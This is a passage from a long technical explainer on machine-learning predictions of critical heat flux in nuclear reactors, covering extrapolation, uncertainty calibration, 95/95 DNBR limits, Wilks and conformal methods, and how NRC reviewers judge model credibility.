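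Errors grew considerably outside the training range, although some models still extrapolated reasonably well. Neural networks became less accurate than tree-based models in wide tubes. Tree-based models sort cases by a series of thresholds and combine values learned from similar training cases. For tubes wider than any in the training data, a typical tree-based model repeats its prediction for the widest training tube.

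Repeating the last value avoids very large errors, but it can still be unsafe. The lookup table's diameter correction makes CHF 18% lower in a 24 mm tube than in a 16 mm tube, so a model that repeated the 16 mm value would overpredict CHF by about 22%. This weakness could matter for transfer because a third of the bundle cases that Furlong and colleagues studied had diameters beyond the tube range.

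### Where the models disagree

Participants also ran their models on ten "slices", each varying one input over 16 points while holding the other four fixed. Le Corre and colleagues saw no obvious overfitting in most models. Predictions mostly followed consistent trends with mass flux, quality and heated length where there were data, but varied more with diameter. A few models gave oddly constant predictions as length, pressure or mass flux changed, a fault that an average error might not reveal.

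The models disagreed widely where data were missing, even inside the overall range of the tube file. An engineer can train several kinds of model and treat conditions where their predictions diverge as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same file can share its errors and gaps.

Some of the disagreement may not matter in practice. One slice varies the diameter of a 6 m tube at a fixed quality of 0.391, a pressure of 14.7 MPa and a mass flux of about 1,000 kg/m²s. By the heat balance, water that enters a 2 mm tube as liquid can reach that quality only at heat fluxes below about 170 kW/m². A model that predicts a higher CHF there is making a prediction for conditions that cannot occur. The engineer should remove any points that break the heat balance before judging a slice.

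### Transfer to annuli and bundles

All these blind tests used tubes, so they don't show how well models transfer to another geometry. Testing this is one of the aims of Phase 2. Phase 2A will cover uniformly heated annuli and unevenly heated tubes, and Phase 2B will cover rod bundles.

The annulus database contains 2,215 measurements from 16 sources, enough to hold out whole sources and still have plenty to train on. If each source contributed equally and measurements within a source had a correlation of 0.3, the database would be equivalent to about 52 independent measurements, four times as many as the blind tube tests.

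The schedule on the OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* page lists the final Phase 1 report for the end of 2026, so the results above are still preliminary. For Phase 2A, it lists draft specifications for November 2026, final specifications for March 2027 and submissions due in September 2027. Phase 2B has no dates yet, although the original plan called for bundle predictions by August 2026.

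## Turning prediction error into a safety limit

A well-designed test produces a list of prediction errors, but a safety analysis needs one limit that also covers untested conditions. For a pressurised-water reactor, that limit is the lowest acceptable departure-from-nucleate-boiling ratio (DNBR). To set it, engineers estimate how large the errors can get and allow for the small number of tests behind that estimate.

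### Noise and missing data

Two tests at the same conditions can give different values of critical heat flux (CHF), because instruments are imperfect and boiling is irregular. Statisticians call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, or noise. More tests give a better estimate of the noise but don't reduce it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, for instance when the training data contain no wide channels, and the right new data would reduce it. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, list five sources of uncertainty in a learned model: noisy data, gaps in the data, extrapolation, an unsuitable model and randomness in training. They add that these usually can't be separated cleanly.

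Which variation counts as noise also depends on the model's inputs. If they leave out the spacer grids, the grids' effect appears as random scatter. Adding the distance from the last grid would let the model predict part of that effect.

Methods that estimate both kinds of uncertainty add the variances:

total variance = average predicted noise variance + variance of the predicted means

Suppose five networks predict 1,900, 1,950, 2,000, 2,050 and 2,100 kW/m², and each predicts noise with a standard deviation of 100 kW/m². The variance of the five means is 5,000 and the noise variance is 10,000, so the total standard deviation is √15,000, or about 122 kW/m².

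### What each method captures

| Method | Noise | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Each network predicts a standard deviation | Disagreement between networks with different random starts |
| Bayesian network | The network predicts a standard deviation | Disagreement between sets of weights drawn from learned distributions |
| Gaussian process | A noise term, often the same everywhere | Uncertainty grows with distance from the data |
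| Dropout | Only if the network also predicts a standard deviation | Disagreement between runs with different units switched off at random |

You can't tell what a method measures from its name alone. In the dryout study by Furlong and colleagues, each ensemble consisted of 20 networks that predicted only a CHF value, so the spread of their predictions reflected differences in training but not noise in the data.

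Wu and colleagues compared the four methods on 1,000 artificial data points whose noise was ten times larger in the middle of the range than at the ends. The ensemble's uncertainty band followed this change well. The Bayesian network's band adapted only slightly but contained the most points. Dropout and the Gaussian process gave bands of nearly constant width, in the Gaussian process's case because the team assumed constant noise, an assumption an engineer could relax.

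They also tried three of the methods, the ensemble, the Bayesian network and the dropout network, on neutron measurements from two fuel positions in SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. All three predicted the measurements closely, but the ensemble's 95% bands were the narrowest and the dropout network's were the widest. The width of a band therefore depends partly on the method, and an engineer has to compare it with actual errors before using it as a margin.

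A narrower uncertainty band counts in a model's favour only if the model's errors are smaller to match. In *Predicting Critical Heat Flux with Uncertainty Quantification and Domain Generalization*, Alsafadi, Furlong and Wu (2024) compared an ensemble with a generative model, which produces many plausible CHF values for the same conditions. The generative model's values varied less, and the team counted this in its favour.

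None of these methods reveals conditional shift, because networks trained only on tubes can agree closely about a bundle and all be wrong.

### Calibration

Stated uncertainties are *calibrated* if they match the actual errors. To check this, an engineer divides each test error by its stated standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed and the stated values are right, about 68% of the results lie between −1 and 1, and 5% lie below −1.645. A *calibration curve* plots the observed share of results below each threshold against the expected share, and perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The *miscalibration area* is the area between the curve and the diagonal. For a model with no bias and symmetric errors, it ranges from 0 to 0.25.

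In the synthetic test of the staged transfer method, with 500 target training points, Furlong and colleagues report areas of 0.018 for total uncertainty, 0.032 for noise alone and 0.106 for model uncertainty alone. They regard all three as good. The areas are easier to interpret as ratios. For unbiased normal errors and a stated standard deviation that is too small by a constant factor,

stated standard deviation ÷ true standard deviation = tan[π × (0.25 − area)]

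This gives about 0.89 for total uncertainty, which is therefore about 11% too small, and 0.49 for model uncertainty, which accounts for only about half the typical error. An engineer who built a safety limit from model uncertainty alone would make it far too lenient. The model uncertainty estimate may still be sound, because the errors include noise it isn't meant to cover.

The team gives no calibration figures for the rectangular channels, where data were scarcer and the shift was real. The dryout study gives some reason for concern. Its ensembles had areas between 0.068 and 0.082 with 7,350 training points, but with nine points the area rose to 0.188 for the hybrid that corrected the Biasi formula. That hybrid understated its uncertainty, with a stated standard deviation averaging 1.9% and a root-mean-square error of 8.8%. This is probably because all 20 networks made small corrections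 to the same formula, so their predictions were similar and shared the formula's errors. The ensemble without a formula overstated its uncertainty.

A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated where the safety margin is small. Suppose 90% of tests are near normal operating conditions, where the 95% bands contain 98% of the measurements, and the other 10% are at the edge of the target domain, where the bands contain 68%. The overall coverage is still exactly 95%.

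Calibration on tubes gives even less assurance, because it can't reflect errors that arise only in bundles. An engineer can rescale the stated uncertainties using bundle tests, but the scale factor is only as reliable as those few tests.

### Deriving the 95/95 limit

US practice for pressurised-water reactors does not rely on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. As Kaizer and colleagues describe it, the analyst calculates a ratio for each validation test:

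ratio = measured CHF ÷ predicted CHF

A ratio below 1 is non-conservative. The analyst then finds a value L that at least 95% of all future ratios should exceed, with 95% confidence. If the ratios follow a normal distribution,

L = mean − k × standard deviation

DNBR limit = 1 ÷ L

The limit is the reciprocal of L because the DNBR is the predicted CHF divided by the actual heat flux. If the true CHF is at least L times the prediction, the surface stays cooled as long as the actual heat flux is below L times the prediction. This is the same as keeping the DNBR above 1/L.

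With unlimited data, k would be 1.645, the distance in standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution to its 5th percentile. A small sample may underestimate the spread or give an inaccurate mean, so k has to be larger. Kaizer and colleagues take k from tables Owen published in 1963. Readers can also calculate it as 1/√n times the 95th percentile of a noncentral t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality 1.645√n. The confidence level means that if many teams each ran n tests and calculated L this way, about 95% of them would get a value that at least 95% of future ratios exceed.

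The examples below have a mean ratio of 1.00.

| Independent tests | Standard deviation | k | L | DNBR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08 | 2.40 | 0.808 | 1.24 |
| 60 | 0.08 | 2.02 | 0.838 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.73 | 0.862 | 1.16 |
| 60 | 0.12 | 2.02 | 0.757 | 1.32 |

Reducing the scatter, as successful transfer could, lowers the limit more here than adding tests does. Going from 60 tests to 1,000 lowers the limit by 0.03, whereas cutting the standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.08 lowers it by 0.13. Where the model predicts a CHF of 2,400 kW/m², that cut in standard deviation raises the permitted heat flux from about 1,820 to 2,010 kW/m².

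Bias also affects the limit. If the model with 60 tests and a standard deviation of 0.08 overpredicted slightly, with a mean ratio of 0.97, the limit would rise from 1.19 to 1.24. Analysts usually round the limit up, for example from 1.193 to 1.20. They sometimes add an allowance for an uncertainty the tests missed, though Kaizer and colleagues dislike large allowances because these usually rest on judgement.

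The tests used to set the limit must be kept out of training, so an engineer with scarce data has to decide how to divide the tests. Moving 140 tests from fine-tuning to validation would increase the validation set from 60 to 200 and lower k from 2.02 to 1.84. The limit would improve only if the smaller training set raised the standard deviation by less than about 10%.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

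- The tests represent the designs and conditions to which the limit will apply.
- The ratios have the same mean and spread throughout that range.
- They follow a normal distribution.
- They are independent of one another.
- The analyst calculated them with the same flow code and procedure as the safety analysis.

Some failures have standard remedies. If groups of tests differ in mean or spread, the analyst can use the more conservative values, and if the distribution isn't normal, the analyst can use a method that doesn't assume normality. It is harder to correct statistically for tests that are unrepresentative or dependent on each other.

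For boiling-water reactors, analysts use the standard deviation of the errors in a separate calculation of the safety limit, which also depends on the core design. The limit must ensure that at least 99.9% of the fuel rods avoid a boiling crisis. If the model overpredicts on average, or its errors aren't normally distributed, analysts increase the standard deviation before calculating the limit.

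### A limit without a normal distribution

Wilks's method, from the 1940s, uses only the order of the ratios. The ratio from each independent test has a 95% chance of exceeding the true 5th percentile, so the chance that all n ratios exceed it is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n reaches 59. An analyst with 59 independent tests can therefore take the lowest ratio as L and be 95% confident that at least 95% of future ratios exceed it. With 93 tests, the analyst can use the second-lowest ratio instead.

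The method gives up some margin when the ratios are normally distributed. With a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the lowest of 59 ratios typically gives a limit of about 1.22, compared with 1.19 from the normal formula. The limit also varies more because it depends on a single test.

That dependence can be valuable. With 60 tests, the Wilks limit is 1 plus the largest overprediction, expressed as a fraction of the measured CHF. On the 60 rectangular-channel tests, the staged Biasi hybrid had a root-mean-square error of 8.5%. If that were the standard deviation of an unbiased normal ratio, the limit would be about 1.21. But the hybrid's largest error averaged 47% over the 100 training runs. If that error was an overprediction, the Wilks limit is about 1.47. Nearly all the difference comes from the test with the lowest CHF, whose error the normal formula would treat as almost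 impossible.

An engineer might respond by excluding that test's conditions from the model's permitted range. This is legitimate if there is a physical reason to exclude them and the reactor never operates under them. Deleting the test while keeping the range would hide the error the limit is supposed to cover.

### What clustering does to both methods

Both methods assume that errors are independent between tests. If errors in the same channel have a correlation of 0.3, sixty tests from four channels provide only about as much information as 11 independent tests. With 11 tests, k is about 2.8, and a standard deviation of 0.08 gives a limit of about 1.29 instead of 1.19.

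Wilks's method cannot give a 95/95 limit from 11 tests. In the extreme case where every test in a channel has the same error, the 60 tests contain only four different ratios, and the confidence that the lowest of them is a valid bound is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. An analyst can enter n = 60 in either formula and get a reasonable-looking number with no sign of this problem.

### Conformal prediction

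*Conformal prediction* is a newer method that also works from ranked errors. In its simplest form, *split conformal prediction*, an engineer trains a model on part of the data and calculates its errors on a separate calibration set. Suppose that set contains 60 ratios. If a new ratio comes from the same source, it is equally likely to fall into any of the 61 gaps below, between and above them. Three of those gaps lie below the third-lowest ratio, so the new ratio has a 3/61, or 4.9%, chance of falling there. The third-lowest ratio is therefore a 95% lower bound, regardless of the model or the shape of the distribution.

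This guarantee is weaker than 95/95 because it holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. The bound from the set actually drawn may cover less than 95% of future cases. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) notes that, with a large calibration set, the bound covers too little about half the time. If the bound is the third-lowest of 60 ratios, the confidence that it covers at least 95% of future cases is 58%. Reaching 95% confidence with 60 tests requires using the lowest ratio, as in Wilks's method. The weaker guarantee is also why conformal prediction can give a 95% bound from as few as 19 tests, while Wilks's method needs 59.

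The new case and the calibration cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Further tests on the same bundles can meet this condition, but tests on a new design do not. To get a bound for new designs, an engineer could draw one test at random from each existing article. These tests are exchangeable with one from a new article if that article comes from the same population, but a 95% bound then requires 19 articles, and the channel dataset has only four.

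Split conformal prediction with ordinary errors also gives a band of the same width everywhere. One refinement is to divide each error by a second model's estimate of the typical error at those conditions. In the artificial example by Wu and colleagues, this worked about as well as the ensemble when both models were sets of decision trees. It worked less well when both were neural networks, because the second network predicted the error sizes poorly.

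Wu and colleagues knew of no earlier use of conformal prediction in nuclear engineering. Two more uses followed within about a year. One of them, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* (2026), applied it to the swelling of reactor metals under irradiation. It measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so the bands widen as the predicted swelling increases. Using the ratio of measured to predicted CHF similarly widens the bands as predicted CHF increases.

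In *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) applied it to the public tube data. They found that it gave rigorous calibration, but argue that a network trained to predict its own uncertainty learns more about how the scatter changes between departure from nucleate boiling and dryout. They first removed 1,707 of the 24,579 measurements, including every test in which the water entered at or above its boiling point, because unstable flow can distort such results. Any bound from the remaining data applies only to similar conditions.

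### Weighting for covariate shift

If the calibration tests cover the right conditions in the wrong proportions, an engineer can weight them. Each test gets a weight w equal to the frequency of its conditions in the target divided by their frequency in the calibration data. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out the standard procedure:

1. Calculate an error score for every calibration test, with higher scores for worse errors.
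2. Divide each test's weight by the sum of all the weights, including that of the new case.
3. Give the new case's own share to an infinitely large score.
4. Take the score below which 95% of the total weight lies.

The third step protects against sparse data. If the new case's share of the total weight exceeds 5%, the bound becomes infinite and provides no usable limit. With 60 tests whose weights average 1, this happens for any condition more than about 3.2 times as common in the target as in the calibration data.

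*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) reports a simulation of weighting with 800 calibration points and a coverage target of 90%. Exact weights gave 90.2% coverage, while a partial correction gave only 83.8%. Also using the weights to fit the model gave 90.3% coverage and made the bands 35% narrower.

*KMM-CP* (2026) states that the guarantee requires calibration data covering every kind of condition found in the target, and no conditional shift. The paper's example is molecular properties, which physical laws keep consistent between comparable experiments. Tubes and bundles fail the second requirement, so no weighting of tube errors can make them valid for bundles.

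### Tests on engineering data

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven public datasets, aiming for 95% coverage. They used three levels of difficulty: a random split, a soft shift that favoured one end of an important variable, and a hard shift to new conditions. The hard shifts included concrete older than any tested specimen, ship speeds above the training range and a new type of engine fault.

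On random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test points in every dataset. Under soft shift, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give a band covered only 40% to 75% of test points on average, and there was no consistent difference in how the methods ranked.

They failed in different ways, however. Bands from tree-based models stopped changing beyond the training range. Gaussian processes sometimes reached full coverage, but with bands twice as wide as the whole range of the output. Ensembles ranked their errors correctly but understated how large the errors were. An ensemble's spread may therefore still help flag risky conditions, even where it can't be used to set a margin.

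The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, gave no band for 85% of the hard-shift points, though its coverage was close to 95% on the rest. On the concrete data, it gave bands for few points and covered only 67% of them. It gave no band just as often with exact weights, so better weights would not have helped much. Giving no band is sensible where data are missing, but a reactor code needs a CHF value at every node, so it would need a fallback, such as an established correlation.

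Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on source data alone. Their results are therefore a strong reason not to apply a tube-calibrated band to bundles, but they are less relevant to limits that an engineer calculates from bundle tests. The choice of settings didn't transfer either, since improvements on source data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under hard shift.

### Why tube errors cannot enlarge the sample

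Bundle and tube tests may have different error distributions, so pooling 60 bundle tests with thousands of tube tests to get a smaller k could produce the wrong limit. For example, the 60 bundle ratios might have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.12, while 1,000 unused tube tests have a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Error sample | Mean | Standard deviation | k | DNBR limit |
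|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundles only | 0.950 | 0.120 | 2.02 | 1.41 |
| Bundles and tubes | 0.997 | 0.058 | 1.73 | 1.11 |

The pooled sample gives a much lower limit, but most of its data come from tubes. If the bundle ratios are normally distributed with the mean and spread shown, about 33% of them fall below the pooled bound, although the limit is meant to allow only 5%. Adding more tube tests would make the limit look more certain and move it even closer to the tube value.

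The same problem can arise among bundle tests. Kaizer and colleagues advise separating pressurised-water data at least by the vertical pattern of heating and by whether a channel borders a guide tube, the unheated tube that houses a control rod. If the groups differ, the most restrictive group should set the limit. A statistical test can detect large differences, but with 10 or 20 bundle tests in a group, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the groups can be pooled. The tube data can still legitimately lower the limit if pretraining on them reduces the model's errors on held-out bundle tests.

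## Making the credibility case for a transferred model

A safety limit depends on the tests and assumptions behind it, so a regulator has to examine those too. Kaizer and colleagues drew on about 40 years of reviews at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set out how its staff do this for critical heat flux (CHF) models. They break the claim that a model can be trusted into smaller claims, each of which an applicant can support with evidence. They wrote about formulas fitted to tests of the fuel itself, so applying their claims to a network pretrained on tube data takes some interpretation.

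### Staff knowledge and binding rules

Kaizer and colleagues released the framework in March 2019 as a draft for comment, NUREG/KM-0013. The NRC's list of knowledge-management reports, last updated in August 2025, still includes only the draft, so the claims and evidence levels below come from that version.

The draft by Kaizer and colleagues is not binding. The official notice announcing it states that the document isn't guidance for staff, applicants or licensees, and that the NRC would seek public comment before using it as guidance. The main binding rule is General Design Criterion 10, a federal regulation that requires limits to prevent fuel damage in normal operation and expected disturbances. The 95/95 criterion comes from the Standard Review Plan, which is NRC guidance on one way to satisfy the regulations. An applicant could therefore depart from the framework without breaking a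 rule, but would still have to convince reviewers who know it well.

Joshua Kaizer and Reed Anzalone presented the framework to the agency's reactor safeguards committee in November 2019. According to the NRC transcript, they wanted to preserve the knowledge of an experienced reviewer who was retiring. Kaizer reported that a reviewer who had the draft finished in less than half the time of a similarly qualified colleague without it. The comparison covers only one pair of reviews and doesn't show that the faster review was better.

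### A tree of claims

The tree's top claim is that the model can be trusted. Three claims support it: the experimental data are appropriate, the engineers generated the model logically, and the validation is sufficient. These divide further into 34 claims that an applicant supports directly with evidence. One of the 34 applies only to boiling-water reactors.

For each of these claims, Kaizer and colleagues rank the possible evidence from weakest to strongest and report which levels NRC staff have usually accepted. One claim concerns heat that escapes from the test section. At level 1, the experimenters have shown that the loss is small but haven't subtracted it from the measured power. At level 2, they have subtracted it. An unsubtracted loss of 2% of the power makes the measured CHF about 2% too high, which is non-conservative. Staff have usually accepted level 1, provided the loss is small.

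The levels are only a ranking, so level 2 doesn't mean twice as good as level 1. Applicants aren't required to reach the usual level. Anzalone told the committee that an applicant with weaker evidence than usual might need a fuller justification, and Kaizer agreed with a committee member that a larger safety margin can make weaker evidence acceptable.

| Claim | Evidence that staff have usually accepted | Level |
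|---|---|---|
| The form of the model is logical | An account of how it developed, with reasons for its main elements | 2 of 3 |
| The validation data are identified | Data kept separate from the training data | 3 of 3 |
| The error is the right one | Errors calculated by using the model as the safety analysis will | 2 of 3 |
| The data are dense enough | Plots of every pair of inputs, with few sparse regions | 2 of 4 |
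| Sparse regions are justified | A reason for using the model in each sparse region the plant may visit | 3 of 5 |
| The datasets can be pooled | A comparison of groups, with the most restrictive one setting the limit | 2 of 3 |
| No region is clearly non-conservative | Plots of error against each input; recent reviews add a search over several inputs | 1 of 3, recently 2 |
| Trends are as expected | Plots of error against each input | 1 of 3 |

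Anzalone himself said that the tree makes it hard to credit a conservative assumption in one place against a gap in another, because every claim has to hold separately. Committee members added that a list of claims built from past reviews may omit a problem that nobody has met yet. Kaizer agreed that the list was probably incomplete, but argued that publishing it lets other experts point out what is missing. Transfer learning is a good test of the list's completeness, because none of the claims deals specifically with data from a different geometry.

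### Validation data and the error that counts

The two groups who will read the case use the word "validation" differently. In machine learning, a validation set usually guides tuning and early stopping, but Kaizer and colleagues use "validation data" for the measurements that quantify the model's error. In the rectangular-channel study by Furlong and colleagues, only the 60 final tests meet that second definition, so an applicant should count the 20 that the team called validation data with the training data.

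Kaizer and colleagues estimate that using the same data for training and validation can change the uncertainty by 2 to 3%, even for a well-formed model. The effect could be far larger for a network with thousands of weights, which can fit a few hundred tests much more closely than a formula can.

The draft isn't entirely consistent about how much data to hold back. It reports that staff have most often accepted a 70/30 or 80/20 split between training and validation, but also that they have most often accepted models trained on 80 to 100% of the data. The draft doesn't require a split by test article, so a random split can reach the highest level. That is reasonable only when the test bundle is a close copy of the fuel the model will be used for.

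Kaizer and colleagues also distinguish the error of the CHF model alone from its error within a safety analysis. In a bundle test, several rods may heat up at almost the same moment, and the temperature rise that counts as a boiling crisis is somewhat arbitrary. If five thermocouples on inner rods respond, and each rod borders four flow channels, the analyst could compare prediction with measurement at 20 places.

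They resolve this by using the node with the lowest departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR), as the reactor analysis will. Suppose a rod reaches the crisis at 2,000 kW/m², where the model predicts 2,100. At that location the model looks about 5% non-conservative. But if another node has a heat flux of 1,900 kW/m² and a predicted critical heat flux of 1,805, its DNBR is 0.95. The safety analysis would have predicted the crisis at a lower power than it actually occurred, so the model is conservative in use, even though it predicts the wrong location.

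The flow code and its settings are part of this calculation. An engineer who changes either has to recalculate the errors but can reuse the old measurements.

### The box and the region inside it

The *application domain* is the set of conditions in which the computer code may use the model. Engineers nearly always define it by giving each input a minimum and a maximum, so it is a rectangle for two inputs and a box for three or more. The *expected domain* is the smaller set of conditions that the reactor will probably reach in normal operation and expected disturbances. Its shape is irregular, and one engineer quoted in the draft called it a "hyper-jelly bean".

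A box is easy for a computer to check, but like range coverage, it includes combinations of inputs that nobody has tested. The problem grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into four ranges gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so 400 tests would leave at least 624 of them empty.

Staff usually look for gaps by plotting the tests for every pair of inputs, which takes ten plots for five inputs. These plots can miss gaps that involve three or more inputs. Suppose three inputs can each be low (L) or high (H), and the tests cover LLL, LHH, HLH and HHL. Every plot shows all four combinations of its two inputs, but no test has all three inputs high.

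Kaizer and colleagues knew of no numerical method for judging data density across all the inputs at once. The convex hull and nearest-neighbour calculations in the later bundle assessment consider the inputs together, so an applicant could reasonably offer them as stronger evidence. The draft lists a maximum distance from the validation data as the highest level for defining the application domain, but someone would still have to choose that distance.

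The draft describes six types of region:

| Region | Where the validation data are | Use of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered | In the region and all around it | Supported by data |
| Localised hole | Around the region, with few or none inside | Generally accepted if the hole is small |
| Edge | On some sides only | Reasonable close to the data; needs another justification farther away |
| Isolated known unknown | Far away, but engineers can justify the model's behaviour | Acceptable with that justification |
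| Isolated region | Far away, and the model's behaviour is unknown | Should be ruled out |
| Outside region | Beyond the limits of the box | Flagged by the code |

Some correlations illustrate the fourth type because they are built to predict a CHF of zero when the flow stops. Still water can carry away a considerable heat flux, so this prediction is conservative, and an engineer can justify the model near zero flow without data. An ordinary network has no such built-in behaviour, and a hybrid keeps it only if its learned correction also falls to zero as the flow stops.

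The fifth type is the dangerous one because the code's range check doesn't detect it. Staff have usually accepted codes that either report an error or stop when a condition lies outside the box, but a condition in an untested corner inside the box triggers neither response.

### Groups, pockets and trends

A single safety limit assumes that errors behave the same way throughout the domain, so the first check is whether the groups of tests can be pooled. Kaizer and colleagues warn against running too many statistical comparisons, since 14 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level have a 51% chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real. For safety, however, a false alarm is less serious than a missed difference, because a false alarm may make the limit stricter than necessary, while a missed difference can make it too lenient for one group.

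Even groups that look alike may share a *non-conservative subregion*, a pocket of conditions where the model overpredicts by more than its uncertainty allows. Reviewers traditionally looked for these by plotting the error against one input at a time. The following average ratios of measured to predicted CHF show how that can fail:

| | Slow flow | Fast flow |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 1.05 | 0.95 |
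| High pressure | 0.95 | 1.05 |

If each cell has the same number of tests, the average ratio is 1.00 at each pressure and at each flow, so neither plot shows a trend. If the ratios within each cell have a standard deviation of 0.05, pooling all the cells gives a standard deviation of about 0.07 and, with plenty of data, a lower bound of 0.884. In the two bad cells, about 9% of the ratios fall below that bound instead of the intended 5%.

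Kaizer's 2015 method examines up to three inputs together and applies a statistical test to any suspicious subregion. For pressurised-water reactors, the inputs are usually pressure, mass flux and quality. The draft reports that this method has revealed several non-conservative subregions that required more analysis or testing. An applicant who finds one has to increase the model's uncertainty there. Finding none is weaker evidence when tests are scarce. With 60 validation tests, splitting each of three inputs into low and high leaves an average of only 7.5 tests in each of the eight cells.

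The claim about physical trends is that predictions change smoothly and in line with known behaviour. Staff have usually accepted plots of the error against each input, and looked further only if they suspected a problem. These plots are weak evidence for a flexible network, because an error can be calculated only where there is a measurement, so they can't reveal a strange prediction between two tests. The higher levels, which call for plots of the CHF values themselves, are more useful if the engineer also plots predictions at untested conditions.

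### The claims applied to a channel model

The network that Furlong and colleagues pretrained on tubes and tuned on rectangular channels is a good worked example. They built it to study transfer learning and didn't submit it for a licence, so the gaps below aren't criticisms of their work. The middle column summarises the draft, and the right-hand column gives inferences from it.

| Claim | In the draft | Inference for the channel model |
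|---|---|---|
| The tests reproduce reactor conditions | Nearly all dimensions match the fuel, and any differences matter little | The channel tests have to match the fuel's channels; tube tests can't meet this claim |
| The measurements are accurate | Quality records, known instrument errors and repeated tests | The applicant needs these records for the channel tests, which may be hard to find for an old experiment |
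| The validation data are independent | Separate from the training data | The 60 final tests qualify for new conditions in the same four channels, but not for a fifth channel |
| The error is the right one | Calculated as in the safety analysis | The applicant should recalculate the errors with the reactor's flow code |
| The data are dense enough | Good coverage of the expected domain | Only channel tests count, and 17 of the 60 lay outside the hull of the training data |
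| The datasets can be pooled | Compare groups and use the most restrictive | The four channels are the natural groups, with about 15 final tests each if they are evenly represented |
| No region is clearly non-conservative | Search for pockets of overprediction | The test with the lowest CHF, where the learned models made their largest errors, needs more tests around it |
| Trends are as expected | Smooth and physically reasonable | The applicant should plot predictions between the tests and beyond them |

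The repeated tests also help to check the final error. Kaizer and colleagues expect the scatter between repeats to be much smaller than the model's uncertainty, and if it isn't, they take that as evidence that the uncertainty is wrong.

The first row is difficult to apply because Kaizer and colleagues require appropriate experimental data both for setting a model's coefficients and for validating it. On a strict reading, the tube data would also have to reproduce the reactor's geometry, and every model pretrained on tube data would fail.

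A more sensible reading is that the geometric requirement applies to the target data, and that pretraining is part of how the engineer generated the model. The draft gives some support for this. According to the draft, the decision to rely on a model rests mostly on its validation data, and even guessed coefficients could be acceptable if the model behaved reasonably and had adequate validation. Weights learned from tubes are at least better than a guess. But this is an interpretation, and an applicant would need to settle it with the reviewers early.

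### Whether tube data count as training data

The draft defines training data as the measurements used to generate a model's coefficients. Pretraining on the tube data helps set the network's weights, so the tube data are training data by that definition. This remains true even if fine-tuning changes every weight, because the final values depend on the pretrained ones.

The practical effect on the draft's scale is small, because both ways of counting the data give a share within the range that staff have usually accepted. If pretraining used the whole tube file, 24,919 of the 24,979 measurements, or 99.8%, were used to build the channel model. Counting only channel tests, the share is 340 of 400, or 85%. But the first figure makes the held-out data look negligible, and the second leaves out most of the data that shaped the model. An applicant should report the two datasets separately and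 show that none of the held-out channel tests was also in the tube file or in the data behind the base formula.

The applicant should also describe the quality of the tube data. For new fuel tests, staff have usually accepted a quality-assurance programme with audit reports, but nobody could supply those for 59 old sources, some of them unidentified. Errors in the tube data matter less if the channel tests are good, because any harm they do should appear in the validation error. Where there are no channel tests, the errors could go unnoticed.

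### Whether pretraining can replace target tests

Nothing in the draft suggests that it can. Kaizer and colleagues give a model no credit for predicting physics beyond what its validation demonstrates, even if its equations come from first principles. If they give no such credit for well-established equations, there seems little reason to give it for tube-trained weights.

Relying on earlier evidence has a partial precedent. Staff normally expect tests with several vertical patterns of heating. They have accepted a single pattern for confirming an existing model on similar fuel or modifying it slightly, but not for a new model. By analogy, a network trained on one bundle design might need fewer tests for a similar design. Tubes differ from bundles and rectangular channels much more than similar bundle designs differ from each other, and according to the draft, it is very difficult to justify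 a model for fuel that is very different from the fuel tested.

Pretraining can also help the case if it lets the network learn the target from fewer measurements, because the engineer can then keep more of them for validation. The draft mentions a small training share and a large validation share as one way to show a model's power. A channel model trained on 100 tests and validated on the other 300 would be more persuasive than one trained on 340 and validated on 60, if their errors were similar.

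### Conditions tested only in tubes

The tube data extend to much lower pressures than the channel tests, which go no lower than 4.1 MPa. Suppose a designer wants to use the channel model at 2 MPa. The network was trained on many tube tests at that pressure but no channel tests. If the engineer built the application domain from both datasets, 2 MPa would lie inside it and the code would raise no error.

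The draft defines regions by their distance from validation data, so for the credibility case, the condition should count as an edge or an isolated region depending on how far it is from the nearest channel tests. For the same reason, an applicant should set the limits of the box using only the channel tests.

The draft lists three common ways to justify a sparse region. An applicant can show that the model is conservative there, that the fuel can't operate there, or that the region isn't really sparse. For a channel model, tube data can't show that the region isn't really sparse. They could help show that the model is conservative only if the applicant also knew whether CHF at that pressure is higher or lower in channels than in tubes. A difference measured at 5 MPa may not hold at 2 MPa, particularly if the boiling mechanism changes.

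The draft also allows a penalty on the prediction in a sparse region, which avoids lowering it everywhere else, but the size of the penalty would rest on judgement. A few new tests would give better evidence. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 8%, the average of ten independent tests has a standard error of about 2.5%. Ten tests would therefore probably reveal an average overprediction of 10%, though they would be too few for a precise 95/95 limit at that pressure. Without new tests or a good physical argument, the safest choice is to exclude the region.

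### What replaces an explanation of the formula

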